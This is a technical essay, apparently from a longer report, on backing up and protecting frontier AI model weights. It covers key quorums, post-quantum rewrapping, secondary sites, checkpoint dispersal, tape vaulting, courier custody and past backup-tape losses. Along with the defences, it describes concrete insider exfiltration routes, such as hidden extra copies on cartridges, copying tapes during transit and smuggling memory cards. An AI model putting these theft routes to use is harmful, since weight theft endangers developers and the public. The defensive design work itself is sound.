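A quorum can fail if too few holders are available when the developer needs the key, or if an attacker wins over enough of them to steal it. The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a disaster and a 1% chance of working for an attacker, independently of the others. Both figures are illustrative.

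| Quorum | Chance that the developer can't recover the key | Chance that an attacker can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 480 million |

Requiring every holder to take part is a bad idea, since one absence can lose the key. Letting any holder act alone is worse than having a single holder if theft is the main concern. Quorums in between are much better against both loss and theft, and 3 of 7 looks like a reasonable compromise on these assumptions.

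The weakest assumption is that the holders are independent. Colleagues in one office can be caught in the same earthquake, and a government can order everyone in its territory to hand over their shares. If four of seven holders live near the data center, a disaster that destroys the model might leave only three people to recover it. Spreading the holders across cities and countries reduces these risks but makes it harder for them to meet. The download takes about three hours, but gathering people who live far apart could take a day or more, so the recovery time may depend mainly on their travel.

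When someone who holds a share of the key leaves their job, a quorum can issue new shares of the same key and ask everyone to destroy the old ones. But three former holders who kept their shares could still rebuild the key. To prevent this, the developer has to create a new wrapping key, rewrap the data keys and destroy the old wrapped versions. Even then, an old backup isn't protected if somebody has already copied it together with its wrapped data key.

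### Ciphertext that a thief keeps

A developer that puts ciphertext in ordinary storage should assume that a capable attacker has a copy. Deleting the original or changing the keys doesn't affect the attacker's copy. The attacker can wait for someone to make a mistake with a key or for the cryptography to fail.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, as quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people's shopping records don't need such long protection.

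Model weights probably fall in between. Newer models overtake the best one fairly quickly, so a rival would gain less from an old copy. But an old model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability, and old weights might still reveal personal data or training methods. Planning for a decade or two of secrecy seems prudent, even if most of the commercial value disappears much sooner.

The two layers of an encrypted backup face different risks over time. The data key is used with a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The cipher is usually AES-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. A large quantum computer running the best known general search method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the right one, far too many to be feasible.

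AI has made some progress against AES, though not enough to matter for encrypted backups. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a better attack on a reduced version of the cipher. The target was AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Full AES-128 has 10 rounds, and AES-256 has 14.

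The wrapping layer often uses public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts and a different one decrypts, so the encrypting device never has to hold a secret that opens old backups. But its security depends on a structured mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, being hard to solve. Anyone who finds a fast solution can work out the private key from the public one, unwrap the data keys and read the checkpoints without attacking AES.

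### The December 2026 findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm won't remove them. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public.

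Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned. NIST published the first standards for it in 2024, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

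Nobody outside the briefings knows how serious the flaws are. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that the disclosures don't make clear whether the attacks break an algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency asked operators to list where they use these curves, but did not single out RSA, an older method based on factoring, or the larger curve P-384. SMBlog has a similar interpretation.

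Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, and the new advice might have named them even without a new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the matter and, in a post that Tsai quotes, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. A developer doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because all of these writers recommend or accept the same replacement.

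On 30 November, Anthropic also published papers on ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard a developer would most likely use to wrap data keys. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM only slightly. Bellovin considers the attack impractical without a quantum computer bigger than the universe. Anthropic nevertheless said it was "somewhat less confident in the math" over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). This minor worry is somewhat larger for ciphertext that has to stay secret for 20 years than for a message that matters for a week.

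### Wrapping keys after the findings

None of this means that someone can now read a stored checkpoint. The advice also gives no reason to think AES is weaker. Post-quantum standards replace public-key methods, not symmetric ciphers like AES, so switching to them wouldn't fix a flaw in AES.

A developer that wrapped its data keys with elliptic-curve cryptography can rewrap them with ML-KEM in minutes, but this doesn't protect any backup that an attacker has already copied along with its old wrapped key. The attacker can keep both and wait for a quantum computer that can break the old wrapping. The developer should treat such copies as possibly readable in future and decide how much that matters for each model.

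Storing the wrapped keys separately would have avoided the problem. A data key wrapped with the strongest version of ML-KEM is about 1.6 kilobytes, which a tightly capped link can send to the key site in a fraction of a second. A thief who copies only the ciphertext can then attack only AES. The developer has to back up the wrapped keys as carefully as the wrapping key, because losing either makes the backup useless.

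The developer could also stop using public-key encryption for these backups. Public-key methods mainly allow strangers to agree on a secret, but here the same company controls both ends and can carry a key from one to the other by hand. The encrypting device would then hold a key that can open old backups. To limit this risk, the device puts the wrapping key through a one-way function after each backup, keeps the result as the next wrapping key and erases the previous one. The key site keeps the original and can recalculate every later key from it. Someone who breaks into the device can't recover the keys to earlier backups, though they can read later ones until the developer installs a new key.

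Backups wrapped with symmetric keys would stay safe even if public-key encryption proved impossible. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI's new skill at finding weaknesses has come at a good time, when the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. He thinks this holds unless AI undermines all the hard problems, or we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where symmetric ciphers work but public-key encryption is impossible.

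A cautious developer can use both methods by deriving each data key from two secrets, one wrapped with ML-KEM and the other with the changing symmetric key. A thief would have to break both. Each backup grows by a few kilobytes, and the developer has a second key to look after.

Signatures may need attention sooner than stored data. An attacker who learns to forge them could sign false firmware for the encrypting device, or a false attestation for the key server, without waiting for old ciphertext to become readable. Intel's attestation system signs with P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda believes are at risk, while AMD's uses P-384. Until the manufacturers change their signature schemes, a developer should require a quorum of people to approve each release of a data key from the key server.

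## A second secure site

Anyone who gets the key can read an encrypted backup kept in ordinary storage. A developer that doesn't want to rely on a key alone can keep a copy at a second site that is as well protected as the first, with its own walls, guards and egress limit. If a fire or a missile destroys the first site, the developer still has the weights in a place it controls, and perhaps machines there that can run them.

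### Hot, warm and storage-only sites

Disaster planners classify alternate sites by how much equipment is ready. A hot site can take over at once, a warm site has some of the machines, and a cold site has only space and power. A Missouri Office of Administration planning guide rates cold sites as low-cost but slow to set up, and hot sites as quick to set up at a medium to high cost. A cold site has nowhere to store a checkpoint, so the cheapest useful option for an AI developer is a storage-only site, which holds copies of the model but nothing to run it on.

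The recovery times below are rough estimates for a trillion-weight model.

| Site | What it holds | Until the model serves users | Until training runs at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Checkpoints and a full cluster | Under an hour | About an hour |
| Warm | Checkpoints and some machines | About an hour, for fewer users | Months, or less if the developer can rent machines |
| Storage-only | Checkpoints | Days, if another cluster can take the copy | Days to months |

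The times for a hot site apply only if engineers have already installed and tested the software there. Even then, the machines have to load the checkpoint, which took 33 minutes on average in the run Lablup studied. The longer times depend on finding hardware. Experts expected Yandex to need about six months to replace the equipment it lost to drones.

A warm site can be small if it only has to keep the model available. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of 72 GPUs that share more than 14 TB of memory, so a single rack could hold 2 TB of weights and serve some users. Training needs far more machines, and few developers would pay for a second full cluster that sits idle. They can use the second cluster to serve customers or run experiments, and interrupt that work in an emergency. A company with several large clusters already has most of a hot site and may lack only a recent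 checkpoint at the second location.

The second site also needs power when the first has none. In Atlanta, Microsoft did without on-site generators and battery backup for its GPUs because the local grid can supply power 99.99% of the time. That allows about 53 minutes of outages a year, which a training run can easily tolerate. But a wide blackout could stop both sites at once if they relied on the grid this way, so a hot site should be on a different part of the grid.

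### Immediate and delayed copying

The amount of work lost in a disaster depends on how the developer sends updates to the second site. With synchronous replication, a save counts as finished only when both sites have it, so losing one site destroys no saved work. With delayed replication, the first site continues once it has saved its own copy and sends the other copy later, so a disaster there destroys any updates that haven't reached the second site.

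The further away the second site is, the longer the first site has to wait for data to arrive there and a confirmation to come back. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 0.8 milliseconds. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*, Microsoft's AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, so a round trip takes at least about 11 milliseconds.

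This delay matters for a database that waits for confirmation of each small change. Making one change at a time, it could complete about 1,200 a second at 83 kilometres, but only about 90 at 700 miles. A checkpoint is one large transfer, so an extra 11 milliseconds is negligible and the link's capacity matters much more. In the largest Meta run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, each training step took about 20 seconds. Sending a 14 TB training state to another site within every step would require a link of 5.6 terabits per second, 560 times as fast as an ordinary 10-gigabit connection.

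Delayed replication is much cheaper and loses little. If the developer saves a checkpoint at intervals of I and each one takes a time T to send, the newest copy at the second site is never older than

I + T.

With hourly checkpoints and a 100-gigabit link, each checkpoint takes 19 minutes to send, so the developer loses at most 79 minutes of work. If sending a checkpoint takes longer than the interval between checkpoints, the link can't keep up and the developer has to send fewer checkpoints.

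Replication copies deletions and damage as well as new checkpoints, so it is not a backup on its own. Guo and Tomlinson warn of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong result, and note that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. If such an error gets into a checkpoint, the replica will have it too, and comparing the two copies won't reveal it. The second site therefore has to keep older versions, locked so that a command from the first site can't delete them.

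### SL5's rules for links between sites

The SL5 draft rules out fast replication of this kind because it forbids direct network links between weight enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the egress limit. The broader SL5 network, where people work without direct access to the weights, may span several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco.

Every link between those sites must pass through two encryptors in series from different manufacturers, following what the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". Each encryptor must also be validated to at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A Level 3 device must erase its keys when someone opens it. Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get NSA-certified encryptors that meet a higher standard, and leave open whether Level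 3 is enough.

Using two encryptors makes the link less reliable. A secure encryptor fails closed, meaning it blocks traffic when it breaks, so a fault in either one cuts the connection. If each works 99.9% of the time, the link is down for about 17 hours a year instead of 9. The draft lists backup arrangements for such encryptors as another open question.

The draft seems to allow small transfers between enclaves through the broader network, as long as they stay under the egress limit. A courier could bring the second enclave a full copy, and the network could then carry wrapped keys, checkpoint fingerprints and perhaps the small weight changes from reinforcement learning.

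One of Thiergart and colleagues' three main open questions is whether a long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several validated encryptors in series. Nobody can guard hundreds of miles of cable, so a state could record the traffic and wait for a way to decrypt it. Network encryptors often use public-key methods to agree on their keys, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 add to the doubt about long links until operators replace those methods.

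A developer can build the hardened, alarmed conduit that the draft requires for enclave traffic between neighbouring buildings, but hardly between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

### Developers that already link their sites

The strongest objection to keeping enclaves apart is that some of the largest AI companies are connecting theirs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN, that lets sites in different states train one model in nearly real time. The company deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for it. Microsoft wanted the sites closer together because distance slows training, but it needed to spread the work to find enough land and power.

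Meta's links are even further from SL5's egress limit. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. At 16 petabits per second, 2 TB of weights could cross in a millisecond and a full training state in 7 milliseconds, if the machines at each end could keep up. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes regional backbones that Meta built for longer distances.

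A developer with links like these may have a second copy of its model without planning one, depending on how it divides the work among its sites. If every site trains a complete replica, as Meta's buildings do, and one site is lost, the others still have a nearly current training state, which is as good as synchronous replication.

If each site holds only part of the model, losing any site destroys part of the weights. *FoMoE* (2026) takes a step toward this arrangement, describing a way to train models made of many specialised parts across data centers without a full replica at each one. That saves memory and leaves less for a thief to find at each site, but it also removes the backup that full replicas incidentally provide.

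ByteDance's training system, TensorHub, sends finished weights to a second data center. During reinforcement learning, some machines adjust the weights while others, the rollout workers, run the model to produce answers for grading. Rollout can take more than 90% of the time, so ByteDance uses spare GPUs elsewhere for it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorHub* that rollout workers need new weights every few to tens of minutes, and that these can total several terabytes. In a test with a model of 9 billion weights, the first group of workers at the second data center received them in 2.5 seconds, and the other groups then copied them locally in 0.45 seconds.

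If a fire destroyed the training machines, the rollout workers might still have weights only minutes old, though not the optimizer's averages. But Ye and colleagues designed the system for speed and consider long-term storage of these weights unnecessary, so it keeps only the latest few versions, mostly in GPU memory. A power cut could erase them all. To make this a backup, ByteDance would have to periodically save a version to locked storage at the second site, which would cost very little once the weights were already there.

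Sites can also train together over slower links if they exchange results less often. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers, where communication added 6% to the work when the sites synchronised every 1,000 steps. Sites dropped out four times without the run losing any training data or using any twice. The model was clearly worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 instead of 28.2. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

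Even this would break a strict egress limit. If each site sent 2 TB every 1,000 steps while training a trillion-weight model, and each step took 20 seconds, each site would send out an average of 100 megabytes per second. That is about 1,600 times the rate at which stealing the weights would take a year.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this conflict as useful. They suggest inspectors could limit the connections of a group of chips so that the chips can answer users but can't take part in a large training run elsewhere. A tight cap at each site would restrict a developer in the same way, so the developer has to choose between that cap and training across sites.

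If the weights already cross between sites every few minutes, forbidding a backup to cross adds almost no security. This is a good reason to use an existing link, but not to build one. Guo and Tomlinson list fault tolerance as a benefit of training at several sites, but warn that connecting the sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure. Attackers could intercept the traffic or insert themselves between the sites, where they might alter a checkpoint as well as read it. None of the measures Guo and Tomlinson propose is specific to these links.

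Meta protects its links with MACsec, which encrypts traffic on the cable between two switches but leaves it readable inside them. SL5's two encryptors defend better against someone with access to the cable. Neither helps if an intruder is already inside one site, because the intruder can use the fast link to pull the weights from whichever site has weaker protection.

A developer mainly worried about criminals could reasonably treat its linked sites as one secure perimeter, with an egress limit around all of them and locked versions at each site. A developer worried about the most capable states would need separate enclaves and couriers until someone settles SL5's open question.

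### A second place to steal from

The Foundation for American Innovation expects leading AI data centers to attract capable states and sophisticated insiders because valuable assets are concentrated there. A second full copy of the weights gives them another target. If each site independently has a chance p of theft each year, the chance of theft from at least one is 1 − (1 − p)², or nearly 2p when p is small. If p is 1%, a second site raises the yearly risk from 1% to 1.99%.

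In return, the developer is less likely to lose the weights. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed, a second site reduces the chance of losing every copy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The second site therefore removes a loss risk of about 1 in 1,000 but adds a theft risk of about 1 in 100. On these numbers, it is worth having only if losing the weights is about ten times as bad as having them stolen, and most developers would probably consider theft worse.

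More generally, if s is the yearly chance of losing a site, a second full copy is worthwhile when

s × harm from loss > p × harm from theft,

leaving aside the cost of the site. A developer in a country at war, where s might be 1 in 20, has a strong case for one. Elsewhere, the case depends on keeping p very low at the new site. A storage-only site can help here, since it has no users, no engineers running experiments and perhaps no network connection. If its own risk of theft is 0.1%, the combined risk is only 1.1%. A hot site needs many of the same people and connections as the first, so its risk is likely to be similar.

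If the sites share administrators or software, their risks overlap. Compared with sites that share neither, a thief is slightly less likely to steal a copy from at least one of them, but an attacker is much more likely to be able to destroy both copies.

A second site also needs its own staff and construction. Under the SL5 draft, every facility on the network must meet all the requirements, including radio shielding, interlocking entrance doors and intrusion alarms. Keeping the required two people in the protected area around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. All of them would need the draft's highest clearance, and each would be another person an attacker could bribe.

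A storage-only site may be cheaper to guard because drives, unlike a running cluster, can be kept in a safe. The draft follows US government rules that allow 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the protected material is in approved containers in an unoccupied room, compared with 5 minutes if it is out in the open.

### Splitting a checkpoint among sites

A developer can avoid creating a second complete copy for thieves to target by splitting each checkpoint among several sites, so that no single site holds enough data to rebuild it. For example, if any three of five sites are enough to recover the checkpoint, it survives the loss of two sites, and a thief has to break into three.

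Secret sharing protects keys well, but it uses a lot of storage for whole checkpoints because every share is as large as the original. Five shares of a 14 TB training state take up 70 TB. Plain erasure coding needs a third as much space, but its pieces can contain readable weights.

Encrypt-then-disperse schemes combine the secrecy of encryption with the smaller size of erasure coding. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk published one in 1993 that encrypts the data, spreads the ciphertext among the sites with erasure coding and uses secret sharing only for the short key. AONT-RS, which Jason Resch and James Plank described in 2011, avoids separate key shares:

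1. The software encrypts the checkpoint with a new random key.
2. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every part of the ciphertext.
3. It combines the key with the hash and attaches the result to the ciphertext.
4. It applies Reed–Solomon coding to the whole package and sends one piece to each site.

Someone with three pieces can rebuild the package, calculate the hash, use it to extract the key and decrypt the checkpoint. A thief with only two pieces is missing part of the ciphertext, so they can't calculate the hash or extract the key. The developer doesn't have to store the key anywhere, which removes the danger of losing it.

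The table compares four ways to survive the loss of any two storage sites.

| Method | Each site holds | Total to store and send | What a thief learns from two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies at three sites | 14 TB | 42 TB | Everything, even from one site |
| Secret sharing, any 3 of 5 | 14 TB | 70 TB | Nothing |
| Erasure coding, any 3 of 5 | 4.7 TB | 23.3 TB | Up to two-thirds of the training state |
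| AONT-RS, any 3 of 5 | 4.7 TB | 23.3 TB | Nothing, unless the encryption fails |

Secret sharing stays secure no matter what computing power or mathematics a thief has, whereas the security of AONT-RS depends on its cipher and hash function. For a checkpoint, that extra assurance is rarely worth three times the storage and traffic, especially since AONT-RS doesn't need the public-key methods whose security is now in doubt.

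If each site has a 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets three pieces in one year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a full copy at one extra site. Splitting the checkpoint therefore adds very little to the risk of theft from the enclave itself. But a thief can collect pieces over time, and if the same pieces stay in place for ten years, the chance rises to about 1 in 130. The developer can prevent this by regularly replacing the pieces with a newly encrypted set and destroying the old ones, since pieces from different sets can't be combined.

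The sites also have to be separate in practice, because one administrator who can log in to three of them can rebuild the model, and so can an attacker with that administrator's password. The machine that makes the pieces is another weak point. If it leaks the key, each stolen piece may reveal part of the weights by itself.

Dispersal doesn't get around the egress limit. At a cap of 2 TB a year, sending the AONT-RS pieces would take almost 12 years, compared with 7 for one full copy. Dispersal works better with couriers, because someone who robs one of them gets only one piece, which is useless on its own. Recovery takes longer to organise, since three sites have to deliver their pieces to one place. That place will hold the complete model, so it needs the same protection as the original enclave.

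### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia has used a second secure site to prepare for the loss of its whole territory. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases, including the population, land and business registers, in a state data center there. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled the systems at home, Estonia could still run essential services from Luxembourg.

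People call the site a data embassy because the agreement gives it protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg guards the building, but its officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission, and its courts can't order the data seized. An AI developer could likewise separate the people who guard a site from those who control what is inside, and it could choose a country that the same war is unlikely to reach.

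The comparison is weaker for theft. Estonia mainly wants its records to survive and stay accurate, and anyone can already look up much of the land and business registers. A leak of the population register would be serious, but it wouldn't let the thief govern Estonia, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run the model.

Government records also change a little at a time, so Estonia can send updates over a network without resending everything, whereas a training state changes almost completely within hours. And Estonia can run its services on ordinary servers, but a developer that wants to resume training abroad needs a second AI cluster.

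A company can't sign a treaty either. Without an agreement between governments, the host country could search the site, seize the drives or order the staff to hand over the model. Even Estonia's agreement binds only Luxembourg, and it wouldn't stop another state's spies from breaking in.

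## Physical media in a vault

A developer can also write a checkpoint to tapes or drives and keep them in a guarded vault elsewhere. Media vaulting costs far less than a second cluster. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the cap must leave on encrypted media, so this is the only way to get a full copy out of an enclave promptly. Banks, hospitals and governments have stored backups this way for decades and have lost many tapes.

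### Tape, hard drives and solid-state drives

LTO is the most common tape format for backups. LTO Program's *LTO-10® Technology* describes current-generation cartridges of 30 and 40 TB, with a top speed of 400 MB/s. A cartridge measures about 10 by 10 by 2 centimetres, according to Fujifilm (2026), a manufacturer.

A 14 TB training state therefore fits on one cartridge. Writing it takes

14,000,000 MB / 400 MB/s = 35,000 seconds,

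or 9.7 hours on one drive. Reading it back to check it takes another 9.7 hours, so each copy needs about 19 drive-hours. Ten drives could each write a tenth of the checkpoint to a separate cartridge, which would cut the writing and the checking to about an hour each.

Manufacturers also advertise 100 TB per cartridge and speeds of 1,000 MB/s or more, but those figures are for data that compresses to 40% of its original size, and encrypted data doesn't compress.

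Tape capacity has grown much faster than tape speed. According to IBM's specifications, an LTO-6 cartridge holds 2.5 TB, and a drive can fill it in a little over four hours at 160 MB/s. Filling a 40 TB cartridge takes 28 hours.

The table compares tape with the largest hard drives and solid-state drives (SSDs) commonly on sale in 2025. The figures for hard drives and SSDs are approximate, as are all the prices.

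| | LTO-10 tape | Hard drive | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 40 TB | 36 TB | 123 TB |
| Write speed | 400 MB/s | 280 MB/s | 3,000 MB/s |
| Time to write 14 TB | 9.7 hours | 14 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Shelf life without power | About 30 years, by makers' estimates | No standard rating; perhaps 5 years | Months to a few years |
| Price | A few hundred dollars, plus a tape drive for several thousand or more | Several hundred dollars or more | $10,000 or more |

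SSDs have the shortest shelf life because they store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, requires only that a data center SSD at the end of its rated life keep its data for three months without power at 40 °C. A nearly new SSD in a cool vault should keep its data much longer, but it would be a poor choice for a copy that nobody plans to touch for ten years.

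Even the most expensive option costs much less than a training run, so a developer can choose mainly for security. Hard drives and SSDs contain their own processors and software, which an attacker could alter to hide a second copy or to attack the next machine that reads the drive. A tape cartridge has only a small memory chip, and the complicated electronics are in the tape drive, which can stay inside the enclave.

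Tape is also slow to copy in secret. A dishonest courier with one tape drive could read only 8.6 TB of the 14 TB full training state in six hours, but could read all of it from a fast SSD in about half an hour. Tape protects the finished model less well, because reading its 2 TB of weights takes only 83 minutes.

### What a courier carries

A courier who delivers 14 TB in six hours moves data at an average of 5.2 gigabits per second, about 10,000 times the speed of a link capped so that stealing the 2 TB of weights would take a year.

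The comparison overstates the courier's speed a little, because it leaves out the time needed to write, check and read the tapes. With ten drives at each end, the whole process takes about nine hours and the average falls to 3.5 gigabits per second. With one drive at each end, it takes 35 hours and averages 0.9 gigabits per second, which is still far above most developers' caps.

Physical media lets a thief move data as quickly as the weights' owner can. A briefcase with 20 cartridges holds 800 TB, enough for 400 copies of the 2 TB weights. Memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold 2 TB, so a person could carry out the whole model on one card hidden in their mouth.

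The weights' size doesn't protect them on physical media, so rules about who may write, hold and move the media have to provide the protection that the cap provides on the network.

### From the enclave to the vault

Each backup goes through the same cycle, and somebody has a chance to steal it or swap it at every step.

| Step | How someone could steal or swap the copy | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
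| Write | An operator makes an extra copy or skips the encryption | All data reaches the writing station through an encrypting device, which logs each copy |
| Read back | An operator submits a different cartridge for checking | A second drive reads the whole cartridge, and software compares it with the device's fingerprint of the backup |
| Seal and log | Someone switches cartridges after the check | Two people record the serial and seal numbers and send the record ahead to the vault |
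| Carry | A robber takes the case, or a courier copies the tape | Two couriers travel together in a tracked vehicle with a fixed arrival time |
| Store | Vault staff remove a cartridge or replace it | The door needs two people to open it, and outsiders make surprise counts |
| Return or destroy | Someone reports a cartridge destroyed but keeps it | Two witnesses read the serial number as the cartridge enters the shredder |

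The writing station should be the only machine in the enclave that can write to removable media. If it receives only encrypted data, an operator who steals a cartridge still needs the key to read it. The encrypting device described earlier can do this, with its output going to tape drives instead of a fast line.

The developer should read the tape back on a different drive from the one that wrote it, because a badly aligned drive can write tapes that no other drive can read. The check must also compare the contents with the fingerprint of the intended checkpoint, because an insider who wanted to sabotage a recovery could send an older backup from the same enclave, which would still decrypt.

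An intact tamper-indicating seal doesn't prove that nobody has copied the tape. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested hundreds of these seals and found that a practised person could defeat most of them quickly with cheap tools. Seals are still useful for catching mistakes and careless thieves.

Timing the couriers is a better check. Vault staff know the length of the route and how long a tape takes to copy, so they can treat an unexplained delay of an hour or more as a possible theft. Copying causes the longest delay when the weights are spread evenly through the full training state, because a thief then has to read nearly the whole tape to get them all.

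Couriers should never carry a tape together with its wrapped data key, so that the developer can still destroy the key if the tape disappears in transit. This works only if someone notices the loss before a thief gets the key.

Staff at the vault need a safe and a list of serial numbers, but no tape drive. Without a drive on the premises, they can't copy a cartridge unless they take it away or smuggle a drive in. Because a tape can decay without any outward sign, someone needs to take a few cartridges back to the enclave occasionally and read them.

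Cartridges whose backups are no longer needed can go back to the enclave for reuse or to a shredder. Magnetic erasers have no effect on SSDs, and those made for older tapes may be too weak for modern ones. Destroying the data key first reduces what is exposed if the shredder fails.

### Custody rules in place of the cap

The simplest replacement for the cap is a limit on how many pieces of media may leave. If guards let out M cartridges a day and each holds K terabytes, the effective cap is

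M × K terabytes per day.

Sending out one 40 TB cartridge a day moves about 7,300 times as much data as the year-long cap allows over the network. The developer can't make this amount small without giving up daily backups, so it can only make sure that the cartridges contain only what they are supposed to.

A training state leaves 26 TB free on a 40 TB cartridge, enough for 13 extra copies of the weights. An insider who controlled the writing station and had found a way around the encrypting device could add a copy encrypted with their own key, and the official couriers would carry it out. To prevent this, the station should fill the rest of the cartridge with data from the encrypting device, and the check should read to the end of the tape. Writing and checking then take 28 hours each on one drive, so a daily schedule needs several drives.

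Blank media need accounting too, because a thief has to write the weights onto something. At any time,

cartridges received = blank + in the enclave + in transit + in the vault + destroyed.

Suppose the developer has received 100 cartridges. If staff count 60 blank, 8 in use in the enclave, 1 in transit, 24 in the vault and 6 destroyed, the total is 99 and one is missing. Nothing else should leave until someone finds it. The count works only if it is frequent and done by people who don't handle the cartridges.

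Counting the developer's own media doesn't detect a memory card that an employee brings from home. Guards can search people as they leave. The interlocking doors that Thiergart and colleagues require at every entry and exit are a convenient place to do this, although the draft describes them as a way to stop one person following another inside. A search is likely to find a tape cartridge but could easily miss a card the size of a fingernail, so removing or blocking every port that could write to such a card is more important than searching for it.

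The last rule is dual control, which means no one is ever alone with a checkpoint. Different pairs of people should handle writing, transport and storage. If one pair did all three, two dishonest people could make an extra cartridge and remove it from every record.

The SL5 draft leaves out the media protection family of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which includes controls for tracking media in transit, documenting each transfer and restricting transport work to authorised people. An optional addition requires a named custodian throughout the journey. A developer could adopt these controls without waiting for the next version of the draft.

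### Lost and stolen backups

In September 2011 a thief smashed a car window in a San Antonio parking garage and took the GPS, the stereo and several backup tapes. The car belonged to an employee of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a contractor for TRICARE, the US military's health insurance programme. The tapes held medical records and Social Security numbers for 4.9 million people, according to Nextgov's *Stolen TRICARE health records did not meet federal encryption standards* (2011).

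SAIC said some of the personal information had been encrypted before the backup. The operating system used to write the tapes couldn't encrypt data to the federal standard, and the facility was still looking for a product that could. The tapes had been in the car for an entire work day, and an executive at a data security company told Nextgov he would have suggested an armoured car.

The police never caught the thief. Several groups of patients sued, one of them for $4.9 billion. IAPP's *TRICARE contractor says insurance will cover breach costs* (2012) reported that SAIC expected its insurance to cover everything beyond a $10 million deductible.

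Most of the claims failed. Boasberg (2014), in *In re SAIC Backup Tape Data Theft Litigation*, dismissed the majority of the 33 plaintiffs because losing the data had not by itself injured them. Only two had plausibly shown that someone had seen or misused their information. The judge listed what the thief would have had to do before harming anyone:

1. Recognise the tapes as something more than a minor addition to the stereo.
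2. Find a tape reader and the software to go with it.
3. Decrypt the encrypted parts.
4. Learn the format of TRICARE's database.
5. Misuse a particular patient's details or sell them to someone who would.

As Boasberg observed, the tapes might well have ended up in a Texas landfill.

This reasoning holds for a car thief, but it should not reassure an AI developer much, because someone who robs a courier carrying model weights probably knows what is in the case. A tape drive costs less than many cars, and any AI engineer could work out the file format. Only the third step would be a serious obstacle, and only if the developer had encrypted everything.

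TD Bank also lost backup tapes. It could neither find them nor explain their disappearance, and customers learned of the loss about six months later, according to *Missing backup tapes reported to TD Bank customers* (2012). The bank's letter to customers didn't make clear whether the tapes had ever reached their destination. The data was unencrypted, and in 2014 the bank paid $850,000 to settle with nine US states.

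Encryption made a more recent loss much less serious. On 23 December 2024, staff of Hong Kong's Official Receiver's Office, which handles insolvencies, lost seven backup tapes on a routine trip between two government buildings. The tapes held personal data on about 76,000 people. The office judged the risk of a leak extremely low because the tapes were in a locked case and encrypted with AES-256 (*ORO reports incident involving loss of backup tapes*, 2025). But it did not receive a report of the loss until 22 January, and it opened an investigation into the staff concerned.

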